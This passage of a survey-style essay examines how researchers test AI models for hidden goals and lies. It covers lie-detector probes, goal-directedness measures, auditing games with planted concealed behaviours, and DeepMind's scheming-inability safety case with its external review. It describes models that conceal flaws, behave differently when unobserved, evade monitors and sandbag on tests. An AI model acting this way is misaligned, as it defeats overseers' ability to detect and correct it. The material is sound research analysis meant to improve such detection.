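The "strong hope" is for detectors that support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as that there is at least a 95% chance that it doesn't believe it has a certain goal. The detector's output would then be the main evidence, and nobody could check it by reading the conversation. Testing such a detector would require a set of undisputed strategic lies and undisputed honest answers, much as thermometer makers could test their instruments in freezing and boiling water. Smith and colleagues accept that a detector trained on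 simple examples might work on strategic deception. They object that nobody could show that it did without such a set, and that a developer would need that evidence before taking a costly step such as pausing a model's deployment.

### What "no lie detected" permits

Suppose a developer asks a model whether it has a hidden goal, the model answers no, and a probe doesn't flag the answer. Let p be the probability beforehand that the answer is a lie, r the share of lies that the probe catches, and f the share of honest answers that it wrongly flags. The probability that the answer is a lie is now

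p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 might catch 31% of lies and flag 1% of honest answers. If the prior probability of a lie, p, is 50%, an unflagged answer still has a 41% chance of being a lie. To bring that below 5%, the detector would have to catch about 95% of lies.

Asking more questions helps if the detector's misses are independent. If ten answers are either all honest or all lies, and the detector flags none of them, the probability that the model is lying would fall to about 2.6%. But if training has changed how the model represents this particular secret, the detector may miss all ten lies for the same reason, and the probability would stay near 41%.

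The developer also needs to know r for this model's lies, but the published figures come from other lies. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy was 0.85 on one kind of lie and 0.52 on another, though both kinds came from researchers. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any model to evade the detectors, and such training might lower the scores further. "No lie detected" therefore supports only the claim that, on these answers, the detector did not give the signal it gives for a known share of the lies in a named test. To conclude from this that the model is honest, the developer must assume that its lies would resemble the ones in the test.

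A perfect lie detector would not flag a sincere mistake, a misleading truth, or a harmful plan that the model openly admits. Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train a model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them. Such a model could deny having a hidden goal without lying, so researchers would have to look for the goal itself.

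## Defining goals and searching a network for them

Researchers need to define what it means for a network to have a goal before they can search for one. Under a behavioural definition, a system has a goal if assuming it has one helps us predict what it does, while under a mechanistic definition, the evidence is in the network's activations.

### A goal as a good prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a small grid, with cheese to its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80% of the time.

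To calculate MEG, we first choose a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the system would want it. Here cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. We then predict the mouse's choices on the assumption that it pursues this utility with some degree of competence. For each level of success, the method uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing else about the mouse. For a single decision, this makes the probability of each option proportional to

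exp(β × expected utility of the option).

If β is 0, the prediction is a coin toss, and as β grows the prediction approaches a mouse that never misses. MEG measures how much better the best of these predictions does than a random guess:

MEG = max over β of E[log P_β(choice) − log(1/k)],

where k is the number of options, log is the natural logarithm, and the average E is over what the mouse actually does. For a series of decisions, we add up the terms.

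The best prediction for this mouse has β = log 2, which gives an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. Its score is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function with a negative β.

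If we don't know a system's goal, we can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this score and the score for a known utility function on an agent that had to cross a windy grid beside a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they made the agent's moves more random. When they made the goal easier to reach, the score for the known utility function fell even though the agent still played perfectly, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that an agent is pursuing it. The highest score over the class stayed high, because the agent headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicted its moves well. They also proved that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it must look at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome.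 An agent working towards an outcome next week should therefore already look goal-directed towards the states it must go through tomorrow.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. Any system that always makes the same choice in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions, so calculating a language model's MEG with respect to its own text would tell us little. If we leave out what the system is really pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence and warn that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

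The score also depends on the situations in which we observe the system. Suppose a mouse moves at random when someone is watching and goes straight to the cheese when nobody is. If someone watches 99% of the time, the mouse moves towards the cheese in 50.5% of trials and scores about 0.00005. On the unwatched trials alone, it scores 0.69. A model that pursues a harmful goal only when it seems safe to do so would produce a similar pattern of scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network's algorithm could reveal which outcomes it pursues and whether it would still pursue them in new situations, but they consider such work to be at an early stage.

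### A goal as a trace of training

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from how a system might have come to behave as it does. One way to generate behaviour is to scatter rewards over every state of a small world and find a near-optimal strategy. Another is to put rewards in only a few states, so that a good strategy has to look many steps ahead. They define the goal-directedness of a strategy as

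G = P(strategy | sparse rewards) / P(strategy | dense rewards).

If the two methods are equally likely beforehand, a classifier can estimate this ratio. When it gives a probability of 0.8 that a strategy came from sparse rewards, G is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

They tested a version of this in artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, where the classifier had to tell optimised strategies from random ones. The most informative clue was whether a strategy ever stayed in the same state. Strategies the classifier rated as more goal-directed did so less often and kept more states within reach, which earlier research had linked to seeking power.

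For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced rewards with training errors. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 on maths problems. One copy learned from its error on a single random fragment of each text, which stood in for sparse rewards, and another learned from its errors on every fragment. They trained a classifier to distinguish the two copies by their activations, then applied it to models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It rated models trained on one fragment per text as the most sparse, those trained on ten as intermediate, and those trained on every fragment as the least sparse. Xu and Rivera call this preliminary evidence.

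The classifier recognises something about how a model was trained, and this carries over to new data. But calling that "goal-directedness" assumes that learning from one fragment per text makes a model pursue goals more than learning from all of them. A board game that awards points only on the last square forces a player to plan ahead, but it is hard to see why scoring a randomly chosen word in the middle of a maths solution would do the same. The classifier may simply detect how much feedback the model received.

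### Whether anything is there to measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither approach can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern ability. A stone that wanted cheese would behave just like a stone that didn't, since neither can move, and both would score zero on MEG. This problem seems manageable. Other researchers have proposed first estimating what a system can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best use of those abilities, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this could help.

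Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, the protein in it, or an end to its hunger. Any of these goals would explain what the mouse did. However precisely we describe a goal, we can add one more condition and get a rival description that fits the same observations. The problem gets harder when there are other agents. If one mouse sees another walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the calculations for such cases grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

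A definition based on internals has its own difficulties. Two networks can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe trained on one may fail on the other. Part of a goal can also lie outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse in a grid that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. A perfect scan of its brain would reveal the search for yellow, but an observer would also need to know what was in the grid to tell that the mouse was after cheese.

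They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained probes to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned. The probes did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded. The experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. The weights determine everything a network does, so running each network on examples from both tasks should usually reveal which one it had learned. The difference was therefore in the weights, and the probes failed to find it. Sorting points into two groups is also very different from what people mean by pursuing a goal.

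Their point about granularity shows that we can't expect a single correct description of a system's goal, but a safety claim may not need one. We can test whether the mouse is after cheese or anything yellow by putting yellow soap in the grid. Similarly, the claim "this model disables its monitoring whenever that would help it finish a task" is true or false regardless of whether the model's ultimate goal is to finish tasks or to please its users. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather watch systems act in realistic simulations than attribute goals to them, though they don't object to measures of goal-directedness as one tool among others, provided that researchers state their assumptions. But a simulation covers only the conditions that someone thought to simulate, whereas knowing a system's goal was supposed to let us predict its behaviour in other conditions too.

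### A language model in a maze

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues combined both approaches on a task where the intended goal was known. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from no inner walls to a full maze.

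The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. One could also describe this as a second goal, and we can't tell from the behaviour alone which description is better.

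They then trained probes to predict what was in each square from the model's activations just before it began its written reasoning. On grids 11 squares wide, a probe that was a small neural network identified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The resulting map tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, although the probe's best single guess was on average less than two squares from the actual goal.

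With this map, the researchers could check whether wrong moves were sensible given the grid the model apparently represented. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an imprecise representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

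That may be so, but any inaccurate map would make some mistakes look optimal by chance, since in an open room two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal. The real grid also predicted about 87% of the model's moves, more than the decoded map did. The decoded map did better only when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, which also makes more moves count as optimal.

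Another probe was used to read the model's plan. It correctly predicted the next move 66.5% of the time after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 41.5% before. Longer plans were easier to read before the reasoning than after it. Beforehand, the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seems to have replaced a rough plan of the whole route with a clearer choice of the next step.

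The causal evidence is weaker. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from runs in which they had moved the goal or the model's starting square. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced the activations in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or immediately before the move. Changing a single layer at the places where the probes had read the map had no effect. Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the decoded map causes the behaviour.

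The researchers present their results as consistent with the view that the model is goal-directed, and as a reason to examine internals as well as behaviour. However, the probes decoded only where the goal square was and which moves came next, not anything that marks the square as wanted. A model asked to describe the grid would need to represent the same square. The researchers also knew what to look for because they had written the goal into the prompt, whereas a search for a hidden goal has no such label to train a probe on.

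### Planting the flaw

Researchers can avoid defining goals in general by training a specific one into a model. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The correct answer is the flaw the first team trained in.

Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. The model's hidden objective was a form of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored), and its makers had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. The tools can therefore contribute to an investigation, but the teams might have succeeded without them. In a separate game, investigators who could only talk to the models could not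 tell which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests.

Four teams are too few to compare methods, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator and the single model with 56. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictitious model with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. They instilled each behaviour by training either on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained every model not to confess, either by using only examples of good concealment or by also penalising examples of confession.

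The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. The table gives its success rate across all 56 models for some of the tools.

| Tool | Success rate |
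|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the network's internals. Text completion has the model continue raw text, sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. "Assisted" means a second model wrote many varied prompts for the tool. Without this help, the three tools did no better than chat alone.

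One hidden behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, and none of the internal tools helped. But when the investigator made the model write the user's messages, the imagined users kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession.

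Internal tools helped in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder that revealed features about regulation and criticism of governments. Assisted prefilling raised this to 15 of 16. But across the models with the strongest training against confession, the internal tools lowered the investigator's success rate by about 4 percentage points on average.

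A tool can provide the right evidence and still not help. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. The investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty was misleading because it made them report flaws they didn't have.

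The definition here is unusually clear compared with those in earlier sections. Each behaviour was written down before the investigation, and tests showed that every trained model displayed its assigned behaviour more than the original Llama did. But most of the 14 are behaviours, not goals. According to its description, one model "secretly wants" users to become attached to it. An investigator succeeds by finding that it steers conversations towards emotional connection, whether or not it wants anything. Planting flaws therefore avoids the need to define a goal, because a description of behaviour is used instead.

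### From planted flaws to natural ones

Developers want to find flaws that nobody planted. Success at finding planted flaws carries over to unplanted ones only if the two kinds are similar in ways that affect the search.

The most obvious is the trace that training leaves. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with short, narrow fine-tuning. They cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, and warn that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose problems emerge more diffusely. A goal that developed gradually over months of training on many tasks might be hard to separate from abilities the model uses all the time. If so, a tool that looks for an isolated change would find little.

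Natural flaws would also have to be no better concealed than planted ones. Success rates averaged 51.3% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations and given the stronger training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, so changing how researchers planted and concealed them was enough to more than halve the rate. On the harder group, none of the additional tools raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which kind of training best approximates the difficulty of auditing future models. A developer therefore can't take either rate as the chance of finding a natural flaw.

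A planted flaw also has a short description, because someone had to write one to plant it, and the investigator's task is to guess that description. A flaw that arises naturally in training might instead be a loose collection of tendencies that cause trouble only in combination and are hard to describe in a sentence. Even some of the planted behaviours were hard to name. One model became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries from another auditing agent described this directly, but investigators took it for flattery and got the wrong answer.

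Finally, every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the investigator knows this. It gets ten guesses and loses nothing for wrong ones. A company auditing a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and ten accusations, nine or ten of them false, would be of limited use. The success rates don't measure how often the investigator would accuse a harmless model. (The original Llama also has quirks of its own, so some of the "wrong" guesses may have been correct descriptions of something nobody planted.)

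Games with planted flaws are still useful for eliminating tools, because a tool that can't find a flaw someone put there on purpose is a poor candidate for finding subtler ones. Probes have also detected "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave only after a trigger, when ordinary behavioural tests had missed the problem. Barez and colleagues cite this as a demonstration that looking inside a model can be useful. But inferring that a tool that finds planted flaws would also find natural ones means assuming that the two kinds are alike, which researchers can't check until they have a good collection of natural flaws.

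### What a failed search shows

If an investigator searches a new model and finds nothing, how reassuring that is depends on how often the same search would have found a flaw that was there. An average success rate may not show this. A rate of 22% could mean that the investigator has a 22% chance of finding the flaw in any given model, so ten independent searches would find it 92% of the time. It could also mean that the investigator always finds 22% of flaws and never finds the rest, in which case repeating the search would not help.

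The AuditBench results fall in between. Using only chat, the investigator found an exaggerated concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. With the summaries from the other auditing agent, the figures were 37 and 41. Searching again with a different tool can therefore be more useful than repeating the same search. But even many searches provide little evidence about a flaw that all the tools miss.

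If researchers search a simplified copy of the network, such as one built from a sparse autoencoder's features, they may also miss a mechanism that the original contains, because the copy can match the original's outputs through different internal computations. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem.

The bookkeeping network in the earlier example gives false figures only when an audit seems unlikely. Suppose researchers train a copy to imitate it on conversations from their own tests, where an audit always seems likely. The copy learns to report honest figures every time. This matches the original perfectly on those conversations and doesn't require a mechanism for detecting audits, so the copy has none. A search of the copy for signs of deception would correctly find nothing.

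Better imitation doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose a dangerous mechanism affects the output on one input in a million. A copy that matches the original on 99.9% of inputs could leave out a thousand such mechanisms, each triggered by different inputs. Today's tools also don't find every feature. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but believes even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic found about 3% of the total.

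Barez and colleagues point to interchange intervention as a way of testing a copy. Researchers run both networks on two inputs, take an internal value from one run, and insert it into the other. If the copy is faithful, the swap should change its output in the same way as the corresponding swap changes the original's. In the bookkeeping network, moving the activations from a run without an audit into a run with one would make the original report false figures. The copy has no corresponding activations, so the mismatch would show that it is unfaithful. But the researchers would have to include a run without an audit, and to think of that they would already need to suspect that audits matter. A theorem that limits how far a copy's computation can differ from the original's, given how well it imitates the original, would not depend on researchers happening to choose the right inputs. Barez and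 colleagues list such a theorem as a direction for research.

Until then, they say, a researcher can conclude roughly that "we did not find the deception mechanism in the proxy model", which they consider far from a useful guarantee where safety is critical. Even with a perfect copy, researchers would still have to decide what counts as a deception mechanism, and the definitions of lying in the previous section give different answers. One clear example is enough to show that a mechanism is present, but showing that it is absent requires a description that would let us recognise every form of it.

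### Finding faults without defining them

The strongest objection to demanding definitions is that auditors can find and fix faults one at a time without them. They can see that a model that invents citations has a fault without defining "safe" or "goal", just as a mechanic can repair a car without a theory of what makes a good one.

Amodei argues for this kind of work in his essay, although he doesn't present it as an argument against definitions. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, to diagnose a problem, treat it, and scan again to see whether the treatment is working. In 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and he set a goal for Anthropic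 of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Barez and colleagues describe a related approach, pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers aim for useful interventions and judge them by performance on proxy tasks, such as finding planted flaws, which are measurable and stand in for the real aim. A pragmatic researcher doesn't need to understand the whole network, and will drop an internal tool if a simpler method works better. Given the AuditBench results, that would often mean putting more effort into varied prompts and less into sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues also think that insisting on complete understanding before deployment could be a trap, because partial understanding and good behavioural safeguards may be enough for many services.

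The approach has had obvious successes, and it suits a field whose central concepts are unsettled. It can support the claim that a model has a particular fault, that one tool finds more faults than another, or that a fault has become rarer after retraining. Each of these claims requires only a description of the fault.

However, auditors don't recognise every fault on sight. One AuditBench model withholds information when it thinks a user might harm an animal. An auditor can easily observe this, but people will disagree about whether it is a fault, and some would want every model to do it. The same is true of scepticism about AI regulation, at least if the model is open about it. Other faults can't be recognised from a single conversation. Praise for an Anthropic researcher's work looks like ordinary politeness until someone compares it with the model's answers to other people.

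The medical comparison also depends on knowledge that nobody has about models. Doctors know how often scans miss tumours because surgery or later illness reveals the ones that were missed. They can also compare a patient's scan with those of many healthy people. An auditor who scans a model and sees nothing unusual has no group of models known to be free of hidden goals to compare it with, and may not learn of a missed goal until it causes harm. Similarly, we can't tell whether a tool detects "most model problems" without some idea of how many there are.

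A defender of fault-finding could estimate the number of faults from how much different audits overlap. Suppose one team finds ten faults and another, working independently, finds eight, with four faults on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's faults. If it also found 40% of all the faults, there are 8/0.4 = 20 in total, and the two teams together have found 14. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way. The method requires agreement about whether two reports describe the same fault and whether it is a fault at all, but it doesn't require a definition of safety.

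The method works if every fault is about equally easy to find. A goal that a model pursues only when it is confident that it isn't being tested would be missing from both lists, so the estimate would not include it. The method is therefore more reliable for ordinary defects than for concealed goals. Repairs can have the same bias. If developers repeatedly train away whatever their tools detect, the remaining faults will tend to be ones those tools miss, even if no model tries to hide anything.

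Amodei thinks it would be premature for governments to require brain scans of AI models, because it isn't clear what companies should be required to do. A law would have to specify which faults the scan must be able to find and how many it may miss, while a company can start looking for faults without settling either question.

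## Safety cases: how evidence becomes a claim that a model is safe

Someone has to decide whether to release a model, however many faults its developer has fixed. A safety case sets out the argument and evidence for that decision. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and engineers have since used it for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case has to state the premises that connect its evidence to the word "safe", so readers can see which premises are unproven and which terms are undefined.

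### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a common safety case format. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object. Evidence is something that establishes trustworthy facts, such as a set of test results. An argument is a rule that leads from the evidence, or from smaller claims, to the claim.

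Suppose the company with the homework helper claims that its model will not recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine to a child. Its evidence is that the model answered 2,000 questions about medicines and pharmacists found no dangerous answer. The argument connecting this evidence to the claim is that children will ask similar questions and that pharmacists recognise a dangerous dose. A safety case states this connecting premise separately from the claim and the evidence.

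A defeater is a reason that would undo the argument. Some defeaters show that the claim is false, as when a parent finds a dangerous answer. Others show that the evidence doesn't establish the claim, which may still be true. For example, if all 2,000 questions were in English and many of the children write in Spanish, the test doesn't show that the model is safe for those children. The company has to answer each defeater, or assess the remaining risk and explain why it is acceptable.

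Writers can use the safety case format and still leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without explaining why the evidence supports that claim.

### What an argument from internals would have needed in 2024

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early framework for AI, defines a safety case as a rationale that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. A catastrophe is devastation of a specified severity, perhaps billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Developers first break catastrophe down into concrete outcomes to rule out, such as a copy of the model's weights leaving the company's servers. They therefore define "safe" near the beginning of the safety case, and the rest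 of it covers only the listed outcomes.

Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent it from doing so, that it is trustworthy although it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. They expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models became more capable.

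Evidence from a model's internals matters most for showing that the model is trustworthy, because a model that behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave could pass every behavioural test. In one argument, called "eliciting latent knowledge", the developer first argues that the model internally represents whether its actions are safe, and then that this representation classifies them as harmless.

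Either step can fail. A model's beliefs may not include the fact that a drug it designed damages the liver, so even a perfect reading of them would not reveal the problem. The second step requires a reliable way to read beliefs, which the lie detectors described earlier don't yet provide. Clymer and colleagues thought that this kind of argument would probably need fundamental research advances. They rated arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. The top three, which did not include interpretability, were monitoring, reading the reasoning that a model writes out, and trying out safety methods on test systems.

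### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case that argued from inability. It addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and covered the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Its top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) broke the argument into parts and examined each one in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

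The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
2. The model lacks at least one of the two.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means knowing facts about language models and one's own deployment, using those facts to get things done, and seeking more. DeepMind supported the first premise by comparing AI with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. This approach avoids the harder task of proving that the model's aims are good.

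DeepMind then built tests for both abilities, including five for stealth. In one, the model had to find an opportunity for subversion, carry it out, and remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system would not detect it. The other three tested whether the model could break rules strategically over the long term, work around a pattern of oversight, and sway a person's decision. DeepMind compared the model's performance with people's.

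Eleven tests covered situational awareness. In nine, the model could complete its task only if it realised it had to change a configuration file. The others involved repairing a broken tool or getting information from logs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of whether it could cover its tracks and evade a monitor, and current models did not reliably discover and exploit the hidden constraints in the awareness tests. The results on influencing people were less reassuring, since models swayed decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. DeepMind concluded that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, and applied the same conclusion to its immediate successors for up to four months.

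### What the external review found

Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the review. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, releasing the tests, and listing many of the argument's defeaters. But they concluded that the case "does not yet justify its conclusion in the strong form stated". The reviewers say they did not try to show that severe harm would occur, so their conclusion doesn't mean that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. They held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research.

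The reviewers' first difficulty was that DeepMind's case doesn't define "severe harm". In a separate paper, DeepMind described it as an incident that significantly harms humanity. Human extinction would count, but a fatal car crash would not, because such crashes happen regularly. DeepMind left society to decide which incidents in between count. The reviewers thought they couldn't review the case without a definition, so they defined severe harm as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

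Whether the first premise is true depends on the definition of severe harm. The reviewers cite two accidents to show that people under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm without much stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Under DeepMind's description, it is unclear whether even that outage significantly harmed humanity.

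The outage is relevant even though nobody at either company was scheming, because a deliberate fault can look exactly like an accidental one, and whoever approves the change may miss both. It is a good counterexample to DeepMind's premise if "severe" includes harm on that scale. If "severe" means something closer to the collapse of a government, the premise might still hold, but the safety case would then cover much less of what people worry about.

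The reviewers also object that showing a model lacks just one of the two abilities, situational awareness or stealth, is not enough. A model without situational awareness might get the information it needs from its prompt, files, or memory that persists between sessions, and one without stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. The reviewers would therefore require DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities.

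Evidence that a model lacks one necessary ability can back up evidence that it lacks another, but the backup is weaker if the same hidden cause could make both sets of tests misleading. Suppose the tests leave a 10% chance that the model has the necessary stealth and a 20% chance that it has the necessary awareness. If these chances are independent, the probability that it has both is 2%. With a shared cause of error, the probability could be as high as 10%, in which case the awareness tests would add nothing.

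The tests provided less evidence than their number suggests. The reviewers counted roughly three distinct tests among the eleven for situational awareness, and thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, and weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in use. They reached the same verdicts on situational awareness.

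Part of that gap exists because DeepMind mainly tested the language model by itself. The reviewers modeled a realistic deployment with eleven components, including the language model, memory, tools, access rules, monitors and the people in charge. Whether a model is safe also depends heavily on where people use it (see the section on rival definitions), and DeepMind's term "internal deployment" could mean its own laboratories or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

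### A model that fails on purpose

A model might deliberately fail a test of dangerous abilities to look harmless, which researchers call sandbagging. The reviewers argue that DeepMind's test results therefore show only the minimum the model can do. They also argue that the reasoning is circular. A model with even modest strategic awareness would have the means and the incentive to fail a test for such awareness, so anyone who trusts the result has already assumed that the model lacks it.

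Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If it has the ability and tries its best, it fails the test only 5% of the time, and if it lacks the ability, it always fails. After a failure, the chance that it has the ability is

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8) ≈ 1.2%.

Now suppose that a model with the ability has a 50% chance of failing on purpose. It then fails 52.5% of the time, and the same calculation gives an 11.6% probability that a model that fails the test has the ability. If the model sandbags consistently, further tests hardly help, because even an unlimited number of failures can reduce this probability only to 11.1% (0.1/0.9).

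DeepMind had listed sandbagging among the defeaters of its own safety case. It said these defeaters were important but the case would still hold in the near future. The reviewers reply that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable.

A stronger defence is that sandbagging itself requires situational awareness, because a model has to recognise that it is being tested and work out what the testers want to see. A model that lacks this awareness therefore can't fake its absence. But the developer still needs evidence that the model lacks it, and that evidence can't come from tests a model could fail deliberately. Earlier models could provide some of this evidence, if situational awareness develops gradually and those models were too weak to conceal it.

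Clymer and colleagues had proposed another source of evidence that a model is unable to perform dangerous tasks. Developers fine-tune the model to perform the tasks, for example on human demonstrations, and see if it still fails. A model may find it hard to hide an ability while training directly rewards it for each step. Clymer and colleagues call such a failure strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies in the demonstrations. The reviewers found no technique of this kind in DeepMind's case.

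### What 3,000 clean trials show

Even with an honest model and a perfect test, the number of trials limits what a developer can claim. A model that fails with probability p on each use has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n independent trials without failing. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is why the three million clean requests in the earlier example support a failure rate of at most one in a million.

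With no failures in 3,000 trials, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%, because a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 0.16%. But if people use the model 10 million times a day, even a rate of 0.1% means 10,000 failures a day. The true number might be far lower, or even zero, but the test doesn't show that.

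According to the reviewers, safety engineers typically want systems that could cause severe harm to have a failure probability of around one in a billion. Supporting that figure would require three billion trials without a failure, which would take 95 years at one trial per second. The reviewers point out that no known method reaches this level by testing a system's outward behaviour alone, even for conventional systems.

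The formula also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble actual use. If the developer wrote 300 scenarios and reworded each one ten times, and the model handles every version of a scenario alike, the 3,000 trials count as only 300. The bound then rises to 1%, or 100,000 failures a day. Counting failures also requires a rule for which answers are failures, and the bound doesn't cover harms that the rule leaves out.

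### What internal evidence could add

Evidence about a model's internals could help because it can provide a reason to expect no failures at all. Suppose we start with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m trials will also be clean is

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

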